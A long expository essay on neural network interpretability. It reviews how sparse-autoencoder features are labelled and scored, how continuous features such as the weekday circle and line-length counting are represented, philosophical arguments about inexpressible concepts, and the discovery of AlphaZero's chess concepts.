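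### The strong feature hypothesis

Everyone in this dispute so far has assumed that a model's activity consists of features that one could list. *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (Smith, 2024) questions that assumption. Smith, who works on SAEs on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, accepts that models represent many features as directions, and calls the evidence for this considerable. The strong hypothesis is that a model's whole computation consists of such directions, each with a single meaning that people can understand. If it were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the model.

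One of Smith's doubts is whether we can tell which concepts are simple. It is not obvious whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds, or whether "greyhound" is simpler than "dog". Adding latents to an SAE does not help, because at the limit it could have one for every example in its training data. Smith compares this to Funes, a Borges character who gives each number its own name and cannot understand why that is the opposite of a number system.

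A second doubt is that some features may play a role inside a computation but correspond to nothing in the text. A program that repeats a step usually has a counter that records the number of repetitions. If a language model had something similar, a labeller might study the passages that activate it at length without guessing what it was. This is a serious objection to the usual way of writing labels, but a weaker one to the idea of describing features in simple words, since "how many times this has happened" is about as simple as a description can be. Labellers would just have to study the computation to find out that this description was the right one.

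In a comment below the essay, Smith says a mechanism that is hard to express in terms of directions would count against the strong hypothesis, but that its defenders could always rescue it by defining "feature" more vaguely.

Smith's most basic doubt draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. A chess player could consult a mental copy of the rule for moving knights, but using that copy is itself a skill. If every skill required consulting another rule, the player would never get to move, so some skills must work without one. A network could likewise follow the rule for knights through many small tendencies, none of which represents it. Any list of the network's features would then omit its knowledge of how knights move, even if each feature were described well.

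## Labelling features with word lists, patterns and sentences

A latent can be useful even if it is not an atom, as long as people know what it responds to. Researchers have labelled latents with single words from a fixed list, patterns in a small formal language, and ordinary English sentences. A more restricted language makes a label's meaning clearer but leaves more features without an accurate label.

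### One word from a list of 98,619

CLIP models turn images and texts into vectors, and are trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a version whose vectors contain 55,296 numbers, only about 300 of which are above zero for a typical image. Each number behaves much like a latent, but is part of the model itself rather than a separate SAE. Most of these features respond to text as well as images, so the researchers could look for a feature's name by giving the model one word at a time.

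Their list combines the first word from each group of synonyms in WordNet with the 20,000 most common English words. They found the words and pictures that most activated each feature, and for most features the words matched the pictures. For example, the top images for "dog" include photographs and abstract logos.

Some features fit the list less well. The one labelled "British" responds to pictures of British money, buildings and food, but the words that activate it most are mainly names of cities. A program that labelled each feature with its top word would probably have named this one after a city. Another feature responds to both dog roses and rose hips, so its label needs two entries. Features can also change during training. One went from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" to "David Beckham", so a label is only valid for the version of the model it came from.

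Some causal evidence supports the names. Qin and colleagues connected their model to a language model that answers questions about images. They switched off the features that best matched the name of the pictured object and strengthened those for a different object. The answers moved towards the second object, although strengthening too many features at once made the language model produce abnormally long responses.

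However, labelling from a word list always produces a best match, even for a feature that no word fits, so having a label doesn't show that the label is accurate. The words also can't be combined, so "blue square" can be a label only if it has its own entry. The list is already about 1,500 times as long as Wierzbicka's list of primes, and it would have to keep growing with the number of things to name.

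### Sentences written by language models

A sentence can describe a feature that has no name. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 a few passages that strongly activated it, with the activation on each token as a number from 0 to 10, and had it describe what the passages had in common. Newer methods are similar, but a common one shows the labelling model 20 passages and marks the active tokens in the text instead of listing numbers.

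Labels written as English sentences are easy to read but often vague. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the labels that GPT-4 wrote for Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to". One of GPT-4's labels, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings.

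A one-sentence label also works poorly for a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) therefore gave each neuron or latent five labels. For each one, they collected 1,000 passages from the top 1% of activations, sorted them into five groups by meaning, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro label each group. OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but its PRISM labels include both quantities and indefinite articles.

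To test a label, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fit it, and compared the neuron's activation on these with its activation on 1,000 random texts. The score (AUC) is the probability that a text written to fit the label activates the neuron more than a random text does, so 0.5 is chance. On GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five labels scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for the labels from 2023. But the average over all five labels was 0.65, so the gain comes from keeping the best of five attempts. On SAE latents, even the best of the five did no better than an existing method. Both scored 0.57 in GPT-2 Small, while in Gemma the best of the five scored 0.54 and the existing method 0.58.

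The five labels are alternatives, like the four senses of "bachelor" in Katz and Fodor's dictionary entry, rather than parts of a single meaning.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

To score a label, researchers use a language model as a judge. The judge reads a label and predicts where the latent is active. There are three common versions of this test:

| Test | What the judge sees besides the label | What the judge predicts |
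|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A passage | How active the latent is on every token |
| Detection | A passage | Whether the latent is active anywhere in it |
| Fuzzing | A passage with some tokens marked | Whether the marked tokens are the ones the label describes |

Bills and colleagues used simulation. The score is the correlation between the true activations aₜ and the judge's predictions sₜ over all tokens t, where ā and s̄ are the averages:

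r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √(Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² · Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)²)

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated, so a judge that always predicts half the true value still gets a perfect score. By this measure, most of the labels from 2023 were poor. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8, though Huang and colleagues count about 1,700.

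Simulation is expensive because the judge has to predict a number for every token. In 2024, researchers at the non-profit lab EleutherAI introduced detection and fuzzing, which need only yes-or-no answers. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines the detection score as the share of passages that the judge gets right. Many researchers instead report *balanced accuracy*, the average of two rates:

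balanced accuracy = ½ (share of activating passages accepted + share of other passages rejected)

A judge that always answers "no" gets 0.5, however rare the latent is.

Detection ignores which token activates the latent. If the comparison passages are random, the label "San Francisco" could score almost as well as "Golden Gate Bridge". A label can also score well without distinguishing a latent from similar ones. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of "plural nouns", a label that 101 features share in one set of annotations. It proposes testing each label against the features that are active on the most similar texts.

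Fuzzing checks individual tokens, but the way researchers build the test can reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts labels for latents. The software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in the non-activating passages and 1.9 in the activating ones. A rule that only counts the marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that read the labels reached 0.838. This rule needs to know how many marks the non-activating passages have, but a rule without that information still scored 0.902 on new latents, against 0.844 for the language models.

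The judges may not have used this shortcut. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's score fell to chance, but one of the original judges scored about the same. Chen also found no evidence that the flaw puts latents in the wrong order, although the test was not very sensitive. Still, a high score is weak evidence for a label if a rule that doesn't use the label can score even higher.

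Simulation has a similar problem. The test mixes a neuron's top passages with random ones, so the judge can score well by recognising the right passages, even if it can't find the right tokens. For 400 of the neurons from 2023, using a passage's true average activation as the prediction for each of its tokens produces a correlation of 0.288, well above GPT-4's 0.160. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the testing procedure account for most of the variation in scores.

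Labels do carry some information, though. Chen also tested a commercial model called Jev on passages cut at random positions from web text. Its predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it had the right labels, and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled them.

### Rare features and false alarms

Suppose a latent is active on one token in 10,000. Using its label, a judge picks out 90% of the active tokens, but also 10% of the others. This gives a balanced accuracy of 0.9, which would normally count as excellent.

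A million tokens of ordinary text contain 100 active tokens, of which the judge flags 90. It also wrongly flags 99,990 of the other 999,900. So only 0.09% of the 100,080 tokens it flags are active. For half of them to be active, it would have to wrongly flag less than 0.01% of the inactive tokens.

The problem is smaller for whole passages, but still serious. If the active tokens were scattered at random, about 0.64% of 64-token passages would contain one. With the same error rates, about 5% of the passages the judge accepts would be correct. Such error rates are realistic. Using labels from one recent method, the judge in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) accepted 43% of the activating examples and wrongly accepted 8% of the others.

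The usual tests hide this problem because they contain far too many activating passages. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, for example, uses only ten non-activating sentences per latent. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 1% would classify all ten correctly about 90% of the time.

Balanced accuracy is also not very sensitive to labels that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives formulas for how scores change when a label covers extra inputs. Suppose someone broadens a perfect label for the latent above until it also covers a tenth of all the other tokens. Its balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.95, while the share of covered tokens that activate the latent falls from 100% to 0.1%. The broader label may still be good enough for a reader who only wants a rough idea of the latent's topic, but it is almost useless for predicting when the latent is active.

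### Errors in the best labels of 2023

Huang and colleagues gave the related example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but a simulation test with five top passages and five random ones will almost never include "2001", so the label can still get a perfect score.

They therefore looked for such errors directly, in 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences, and the neurons responded to 64% of them. The researchers also collected texts that activated each neuron, and the labels covered only 50% of these. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday". Among these 300 neurons, labels with higher simulation scores did not have fewer errors.

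Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identified neurons that carry information the model uses. In one task, GPT-2 XL completed sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". The researchers replaced the activations of some neurons with those from the same sentence about another country. If those neurons carry the information about the country, the model should name the other country's capital. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words worked much better. The labels were therefore a poor guide to which neurons carried the information.

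Since 2023, much of the research has moved from neurons to SAE latents, and more tests involve steering. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare the text a model wrote with a latent strengthened to the text it wrote with the latent switched off. A label scores high if it fits only the first text. The best sentence labels averaged between 0.40 and 0.52 on three SAEs, with standard deviations about as large as the averages, so labels predict the effects of some latents well and of others hardly at all. Feldhus and Kopf note that most automated scores still measure correlation, not causation.

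### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents from each SAE and judged the labels by fuzzing. In the larger models, the labels for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control where each word got a new random vector every time it appeared.

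Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference between trained and random networks, but their model had only one layer. Heap and colleagues also found a larger difference in small models than in large ones. In Bricken and colleagues' random network, the only latents that made much sense were those that respond to a single token. Such latents may explain much of Heap and colleagues' result. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so an SAE can find latents for particular words, and a label like "the word 'harbour'" is short and accurate. In trained networks, latents in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens than those in earlier layers, while in random networks they still respond to only one token or a few.

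Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that SAEs find something of interest in trained models. They cite earlier research in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds to the doubts. As Chen summarises it, even SAEs with random directions can score close to ordinary ones. Chen's test with shuffled labels doesn't resolve these doubts, because a correct label for an uninteresting latent would pass it.

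A high proportion of latents with good labels is weak evidence that English can describe what the model has learned if many of those latents just reflect which words are in the text. The labelling models may also be biased. Feldhus and Kopf ask whether these models tend to produce simple descriptions, such as names of cities, and miss more abstract ones, such as subject-verb agreement.

### Patterns built from symbols, lexemes and fields

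Huang and colleagues suggested replacing English with a formal language whose expressions have exact meanings. Boggust and colleagues designed one that resembles the regular expressions programmers use to search text. It has three primitives, called *symbol*, *lexeme* and *field*, and several ways to combine or restrict them:

| Component | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact text "color" |
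| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | "color", "colors", "coloring" and other forms of the word |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | "red", "blue" and other colours |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies" |
| Sequence | `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` | A politician's title followed by their last name |
| Optional part | `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` | "a red rose" and "a daisy" |

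A vertical bar means "or". The following pattern therefore matches a colour, then "and" or "or", then another colour, as in "black and white":

`[:field color:]([:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:])[:field color:]`

An ordinary regular expression would need a list of all the colours. Here, a language model decides what counts as one.

GPT-4o-mini wrote patterns and two kinds of sentence to label latents in GPT-2 Small, and then judged those labels. In the table, "clarity" measures whether texts written to fit the label activate the latent more than random texts do.

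| Type of label | Clarity | Detection | Fuzzing | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, in the style of Bills and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Sentences from passages with marked tokens | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Patterns | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.37 |

The patterns are close to the better sentences on clarity but behind them on the other three measures, so Boggust and colleagues' conclusion that patterns are as accurate as sentences is only partly true. In two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the patterns were again about level on clarity but 0.06 to 0.09 behind on detection and fuzzing. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the patterns, because GPT-4o-mini was given only 10 passages when it wrote them, compared with 20 for the better sentences, and had to learn the new pattern language from a short prompt.

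Patterns were also shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for sentences in the better format. When GPT-4o-mini labelled the same latent again from different passages, it produced an identical pattern 33.6% of the time but never an identical sentence in that format. This consistency makes it easier to notice when two latents have the same function.

The researchers also tested the labels on 24 AI experts from their own organisation. Each expert read labels for six latents and, for each, wrote three phrases that should activate the latent and one that should narrowly fail to. The experts did as well or better with patterns than with sentences on 9 of the 12 latents. For a latent that responds to times followed by "p.m.", everyone who saw the pattern `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` included "p.m.", while one reader of the sentence thought that any evening time would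 do. Boggust and colleagues had chosen latents for which both labels were accurate, so the study tests how well people understand accurate labels but doesn't measure how often labels are accurate.

### Atoms of meaning or convenient categories?

Semantic Regexes come closer to decomposition than free sentences do, because every label combines a few components by explicit rules. But the components only specify whether to take a word literally, include its other forms or treat it as the name of a category, and are not themselves meanings. "Field", for example, describes nothing until someone adds a word like "color", and any English word or phrase can be added. This resembles Harley's analysis of verbs, in which a few fixed templates surround a root that nobody breaks down.

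One of the primitives can be defined within the language. `[:lexeme color:]` is equivalent to a list of symbols for "color", "colors", "coloring" and so on, separated by vertical bars. It is a primitive because writing out the list would be tedious.

Boggust and colleagues found their components by looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia. They added a component when it would help describe a pattern they kept seeing, and stopped when they could describe every feature they had examined. They expect to add or change components as researchers learn more. This is a sensible way to design a notation, but decomposition requires a set of primitives fixed beforehand. Their components are convenient categories, and turning the patterns into real decompositions would also require explications of words like "musician" and "flower".

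Those words bring the vagueness of English back into the patterns. The label `[:field musician:]`, given to a latent that responds to famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would activate it too. The language also has no component for "the same word as before", which it would need to describe the copying features that Hoang and colleagues studied. One could write this in the free text of a context, but then an English phrase would express the whole idea.

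Patterns also don't show how strongly a latent responds to a text, because a text either matches or does not. One latent in the user study responded strongly to days of the week in full sentences, but only weakly to a day on its own. Many of the experts given the pattern `[:field days of the week:]` wrote just "Monday", which matches the pattern but barely activates the latent.

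## Weekdays and character counts: features that vary continuously

The label "days of the week" may fit a latent well but omit how the days relate to one another. In several language models, the activations for the seven days form a rough circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. A circle spans two dimensions, so a label for a single direction can describe only part of it.

### The weekday circle

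In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles by grouping SAE latents that point in similar directions. Training tends to place many latents around a circle, because covering its plane with very few would often require two to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The researchers rebuilt activations from one group of latents at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2 Small, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, had circles for weekdays and months.

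Two ordinary features plotted against each other also fill a plane, so the researchers needed a test for features that are two-dimensional in their own right. The test allows any rotation and shift of the axes, which gives new coordinates a and b. A feature is *reducible* if some choice of axes makes a and b statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be. It is also reducible if some choice puts part of the points exactly on a line that all the others avoid, as when each breed of dog has an axis of its own. Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so two indices measure how close they come:

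S = min I(a; b)

M = max P(|v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²])

The point f is a point on the plot, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one coordinate helps predict the other. S is the lowest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. M is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around a line. The line's position depends on v and c, and ε, set to 0.1, controls the band's width.

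An irreducible feature has a high S and a low M. A circle has a high S because a point's horizontal position always narrows its vertical position to two values, and a low M because no narrow band contains most of the points. Among 1,000 groups of latents in GPT-2, the weekdays ranked 9th on a score that combines S and M, the years 15th and the months 28th. Engels and colleagues were unsure whether some other high-scoring groups were features they had failed to interpret.

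They also tested whether models use the circles. Given prompts like "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B chose the right day in 31 of 49 cases and Llama 3 8B in 29. On similar questions about months, they were right in 125 and 143 of 144 cases. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to the ideal position of another day, which for day number k is

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

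They replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. With the circle from the SAE in layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the answer that fit the new day became, on average, about seven times as likely as the original answer.

A model can represent the weekdays in a circle without being able to calculate with it, though. GPT-2 got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, about as many as it would by guessing.

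### Between Monday and Tuesday

If the circle is continuous, the points between two days should mean something too. Engels and colleagues saw signs of this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" moved it towards Sunday. If the point halfway between two days stood for midnight, the names of the seven days would not be enough to label the circle.

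In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in three models and concluded that the weekdays are more like seven separate states arranged in a circle. They moved an activation around the ring at constant speed in an early layer. The model's output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Wurgaft and colleagues had found smooth changes earlier in 2026, but they edited a late layer, after which the model has little computation left to amplify or suppress differences.

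The time of day lay almost entirely outside the plane of the circle. In sentences like "It was 9 pm on Monday", the clock time turned the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" turned it by similar amounts. The researchers then had Llama 3.1 8B predict when a train would leave. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted departure time by at most about a minute. Moving it the same distance along the direction that separates "early" from "late" changed the prediction by more than an hour.

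The halfway point doesn't mean "Monday or Tuesday" either. For sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed close to the spoke of one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the wording became less certain. Activations from web text also left gaps between the days, falling into seven clusters once the researchers had subtracted the effect that the preceding words have on all seven days alike.

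So a point seems better described as "Tuesday", with some indication of confidence, than as a position on a ring. This also complicates the test for irreducibility, since seven exact points would fail the strict definition. A line can pass through two of them and miss the other five. But weekdays are already a discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts, such as colour, for future work.

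### Counting the characters in a line

Many documents have a maximum line width, so a model that predicts their text has to predict the line breaks. The tokens it receives don't indicate their length, so it has to work out how many characters the line already contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

They averaged the model's activations separately for each count from 1 to 150 characters. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. A straight-line fit also predicts the count very well, with an R² of 0.985, so a researcher who relied on that fit alone might wrongly conclude that the count has a single direction. The curve is a compromise, because 150 clearly separated points along a single direction would need a huge range of lengths, while giving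 each count a direction at right angles to all the others would need 150 dimensions.

To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers took a line of 42 characters, subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they edited only the six dimensions.

The SAE-like dictionary in this study covers the curve with ten latents. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Dictionaries of different sizes divide the curve similarly, so the latents are less arbitrary than the results on splitting might suggest. But ten labels with overlapping ranges are a clumsy way to express a single quantity. Gurnee and colleagues call this problem a "complexity tax".

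The labels were also hard to find. The researchers saw dozens of latents that seemed related to line breaks, but couldn't tell them apart by reading the passages that activated them. The differences became clear only when they tested the latents on text they had wrapped to known widths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports a similar problem in other models, where automatic labels often miss what such latents contribute to the counting.

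### A word and a number

"About 42 characters since the last line break" seems a good description of a point on this curve. A whole number is precise enough, because probes that estimate the count from the activation are typically off by about five characters. The phrase uses a numeral, as the definition of base64 did, but numerals are a small addition to a list of primitives.

The description should specify that the curve represents the model's estimate of the count, which can be wrong. For example, Gurnee and colleagues inserted into ordinary prose the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. The string interfered with some of the attention heads that help with counting and disrupted the prediction of the line break. As with the weekdays, a full description would also include confidence, which the researchers associate with how far the activation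 extends into the six dimensions.

The number also doesn't show how the model uses the curve's shape. To detect that a line is almost full, some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The count and the width then match most closely just before the line runs out. If each had only one direction, this comparison would amount to multiplying two numbers, and the product has no natural threshold.

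*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) gives some evidence of how much the shape adds. Researchers trained small add-ons to a language model in several ways and measured the error in its line breaks. The error was 4.6 characters after training on the task itself, 7.3 after training towards an idealised helix, and 7.9 after training towards the correct number. The shape was therefore a slightly better target than the number, but training on the task worked much better than either.

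### From kind to cruel

Adjectives often describe qualities that vary by degree, since a person can be slightly or extremely kind. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied 28 such scales, including kind–cruel and foolish–wise, using embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before any processing. For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and averaged the differences to get a direction. The positions of 301 words along these directions correlated with human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7.

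The scales overlap a good deal. Three dimensions account for 40% to 55% of the variation in the words' positions, compared with about 11% if the scales were unrelated. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found three similar dimensions in human ratings, which they usually call evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the first dimension is clearly evaluation and the third is roughly activity, but the second runs from bland to colourful.

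This apparent decomposition into three primitives, with a number for each, has the same problem as Einstein's remainder. It leaves out about half of the variation, which presumably includes much of what distinguishes "kind" from "beautiful", since both are good.

The overlap seems to be part of what the scales mean. When Kozlowski and colleagues transformed the embeddings to remove it, the correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. The overlap also affects steering. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" makes the model more likely to call winter kind, and such side effects grow with the cosine similarity between the two scales' directions. A description of the "beautiful" direction that mentions only beauty would leave out these side effects.

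### More directions than sentences

A general argument seems to show that most features cannot be described exactly, however many words and numbers people use. Every English sentence is a finite string of characters from a finite alphabet, so one could in principle list them all, from shortest to longest and alphabetically within each length. Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain every real number. Each direction in a plane corresponds to an angle, which is a real number, so no list can contain every direction either. Almost all directions therefore have no sentence that describes them exactly.

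The conclusion is false for real models. A computer stores each number in an activation with limited precision, so only finitely many activations are possible. A text can specify any of them exactly by listing its numbers, though this may take thousands of bits. Such a list is not a useful description, but the cardinality argument only concerns whether a description exists.

Even if a feature varies with unlimited precision, an approximate description is usually enough. In a plane, 360 evenly spaced labels put every direction within half a degree of a labelled one. In 512 dimensions, the same precision takes astronomically more labels, but still a finite number. A description also only has to capture differences that affect the model's output, so for the weekdays, seven words and a level of confidence may be enough.

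A formula can also describe infinitely many directions at once. If k can be any number in the expression for the weekday circle, the expression covers every point on the circle, including those that no sentence describes individually. This doesn't contradict Cantor, because there are only as many formulas as sentences, and most points still have no description of their own. But with a formula for the whole circle, nobody needs to describe each point separately.

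The formula doesn't explain what k means. A reader who has only the formula knows where the third point is, but not that it stands for Wednesday. In the cases so far, people already had a word for the quantity that varies. If a model had a curve for a quantity no one had thought of, researchers could describe its shape perfectly and still not know what it represents. That seems a much more serious obstacle than the number of directions.

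### Can people say whatever they can think?

Some philosophers have held that language has no such gaps. In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle proposed that whatever can be meant can be said, though speakers may first have to add words to their language. He did not claim that the words would produce every intended effect in the hearer, such as an emotion. Katz held that every language can express every proposition. *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* explains that a missing word is no objection to this view, because speakers can coin the word and define it with words they already have.

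These principles remain disputed. Enos (2022), in *Philosophy and Translatability*, concludes that counterexamples from linguists severely damage Katz's claim that anything sayable in one language can be translated into any other without loss, though a weaker claim may survive. Fraissler (2021), in *Thought, Language, and Reasoning*, defends Searle's principle against possible counterexamples such as metaphor.

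It is hard to find a counterexample in one's own language, because stating what can't be stated is a contradiction. Hofweber (2006), in *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions*, therefore starts with an older language. Ancient Greek had no expression for "tasting better than Diet Pepsi", and English will probably look just as limited to speakers of some future language. But whether the Greeks could express this property depends on what "express" means:

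| Sense of "expressible" | What it requires | Could Ancient Greek express it? |
|---|---|---|
| By the language | A phrase that expresses the property in every context | No |
| By its speakers in fact | A phrase that expresses it in some context they were actually in | No |
| By its speakers, loosely | A phrase that would express it in some possible context | Yes: "tasting better than this", with a Diet Pepsi on the table |

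Hofweber uses the loose sense to answer a version of the cardinality argument. There are more properties of the form "larger than r", where r is a real number, than there are phrases in English. But "larger than this" can express any of them if the context supplies the number. Similarly, "active along this direction" expresses a property of activations exactly, and a researcher who has the direction in a file can point to it. A reader without the file learns nothing from the phrase, so it is like the name "A/1/3450" rather than a description.

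Even if Searle's principle is true, it covers only what people can mean, and a model might represent something that people can't think. In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (2017), Hofweber distinguishes what people can't think from what they merely lack the time to state. No one could state the distance between every two grains of sand on Earth, but only because there are too many distances to list. A honeybee can't represent an economic crisis in Greece however long it lives, and there may similarly be things that people can't represent but some other kind of mind can.

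Hofweber tests for such a limit by asking whether a being that grasped the truth in question and spoke our language could communicate it to us. The being might give us one of its own predicates, such as "is wallereanesfsa". Hofweber suggests that we might then represent the property without understanding it. By the standards used here, we would have a name for the feature but not a description of it.

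## AlphaZero's chess concepts and the grandmasters who studied them

People might be able to learn an unfamiliar concept from examples even if nobody can describe it. Chess is a good test of this because computers play it much better than people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that researchers can read many human concepts from its network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. PNAS published a later version as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

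### Better and worse lines of play

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The search uses these estimates to explore continuations and pick the most promising one.

Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in the network's activations. They assume that AlphaZero prefers one line to another because some concept, such as the activity of its pieces, is more present along the better line. So they look for a direction v along which the activations from the better line, z⁺, extend at least as far as those from a worse line, z⁻:

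minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries, ignoring their signs. Minimising it tends to set most entries to zero, which is meant to keep irrelevant information out of the concept. Taken literally, the formula would also accept a v that is zero everywhere, so a working version needs a margin. In the following toy example, v has to score at least 1 on the difference between the two lines at each step:

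| Step | Better line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 2, 1) | (0, −1, 2) |
| 2 | (2, 0, 5) | (3, 1, 2) | (−1, −1, 3) |

The vectors (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5) both meet the two conditions. The method returns the second because its entries have a total size of 0.5, while those of the first total 1. With only one pair of lines, the researchers can't tell whether AlphaZero chooses the better line because the third number is high or because the second is low. They therefore add other worse lines, which branch off after one or more moves, and each of these rules out some directions.

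When AlphaZero's plan is to *avoid* something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They ignore pairs of lines that the search rates about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also start from positions where two versions of AlphaZero rate different moves as best. The versions are 75 rating points apart, so by the usual formula the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. Choosing these positions favours concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training.

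After finding a direction, the researchers look for other positions where it separates the better line from a worse one. These positions, called *prototypes*, serve as puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

### Filters for teachability and novelty

Many directions found in this way represent familiar concepts or fit only one position. To find those that represent something teachable, Schut and colleagues used earlier versions of AlphaZero, saved during training, as students. For each concept, they chose the latest version that matched the final AlphaZero's top move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. Such a student could play chess but apparently hadn't learned the concept. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates.

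The researchers then trained the student to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, and tested it on the rest. Because a strong teacher might improve a weak student with any positions, they also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students that trained on prototypes learned the concept faster. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they played these positions as well as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of learning from its own games.

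However, these students also improved more on *random* positions than the students that had trained on random positions, so some of what they learned from the prototypes was useful in chess generally. The students saw only positions and moves, not the direction v itself. Their success shows that the prototypes have something teachable in common, but not that AlphaZero uses v to choose its moves.

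The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with human ones. The researchers ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions along which each set of activations varies. They then tried to rebuild v from k of these directions at a time:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this number was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

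Some independent evidence suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games don't. In one late layer, the activations from its games spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for games between human grandmasters. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers encode them with only 50% to 65% accuracy. The deeper layers may use less familiar concepts, or they may have dropped information that the network no longer needs.

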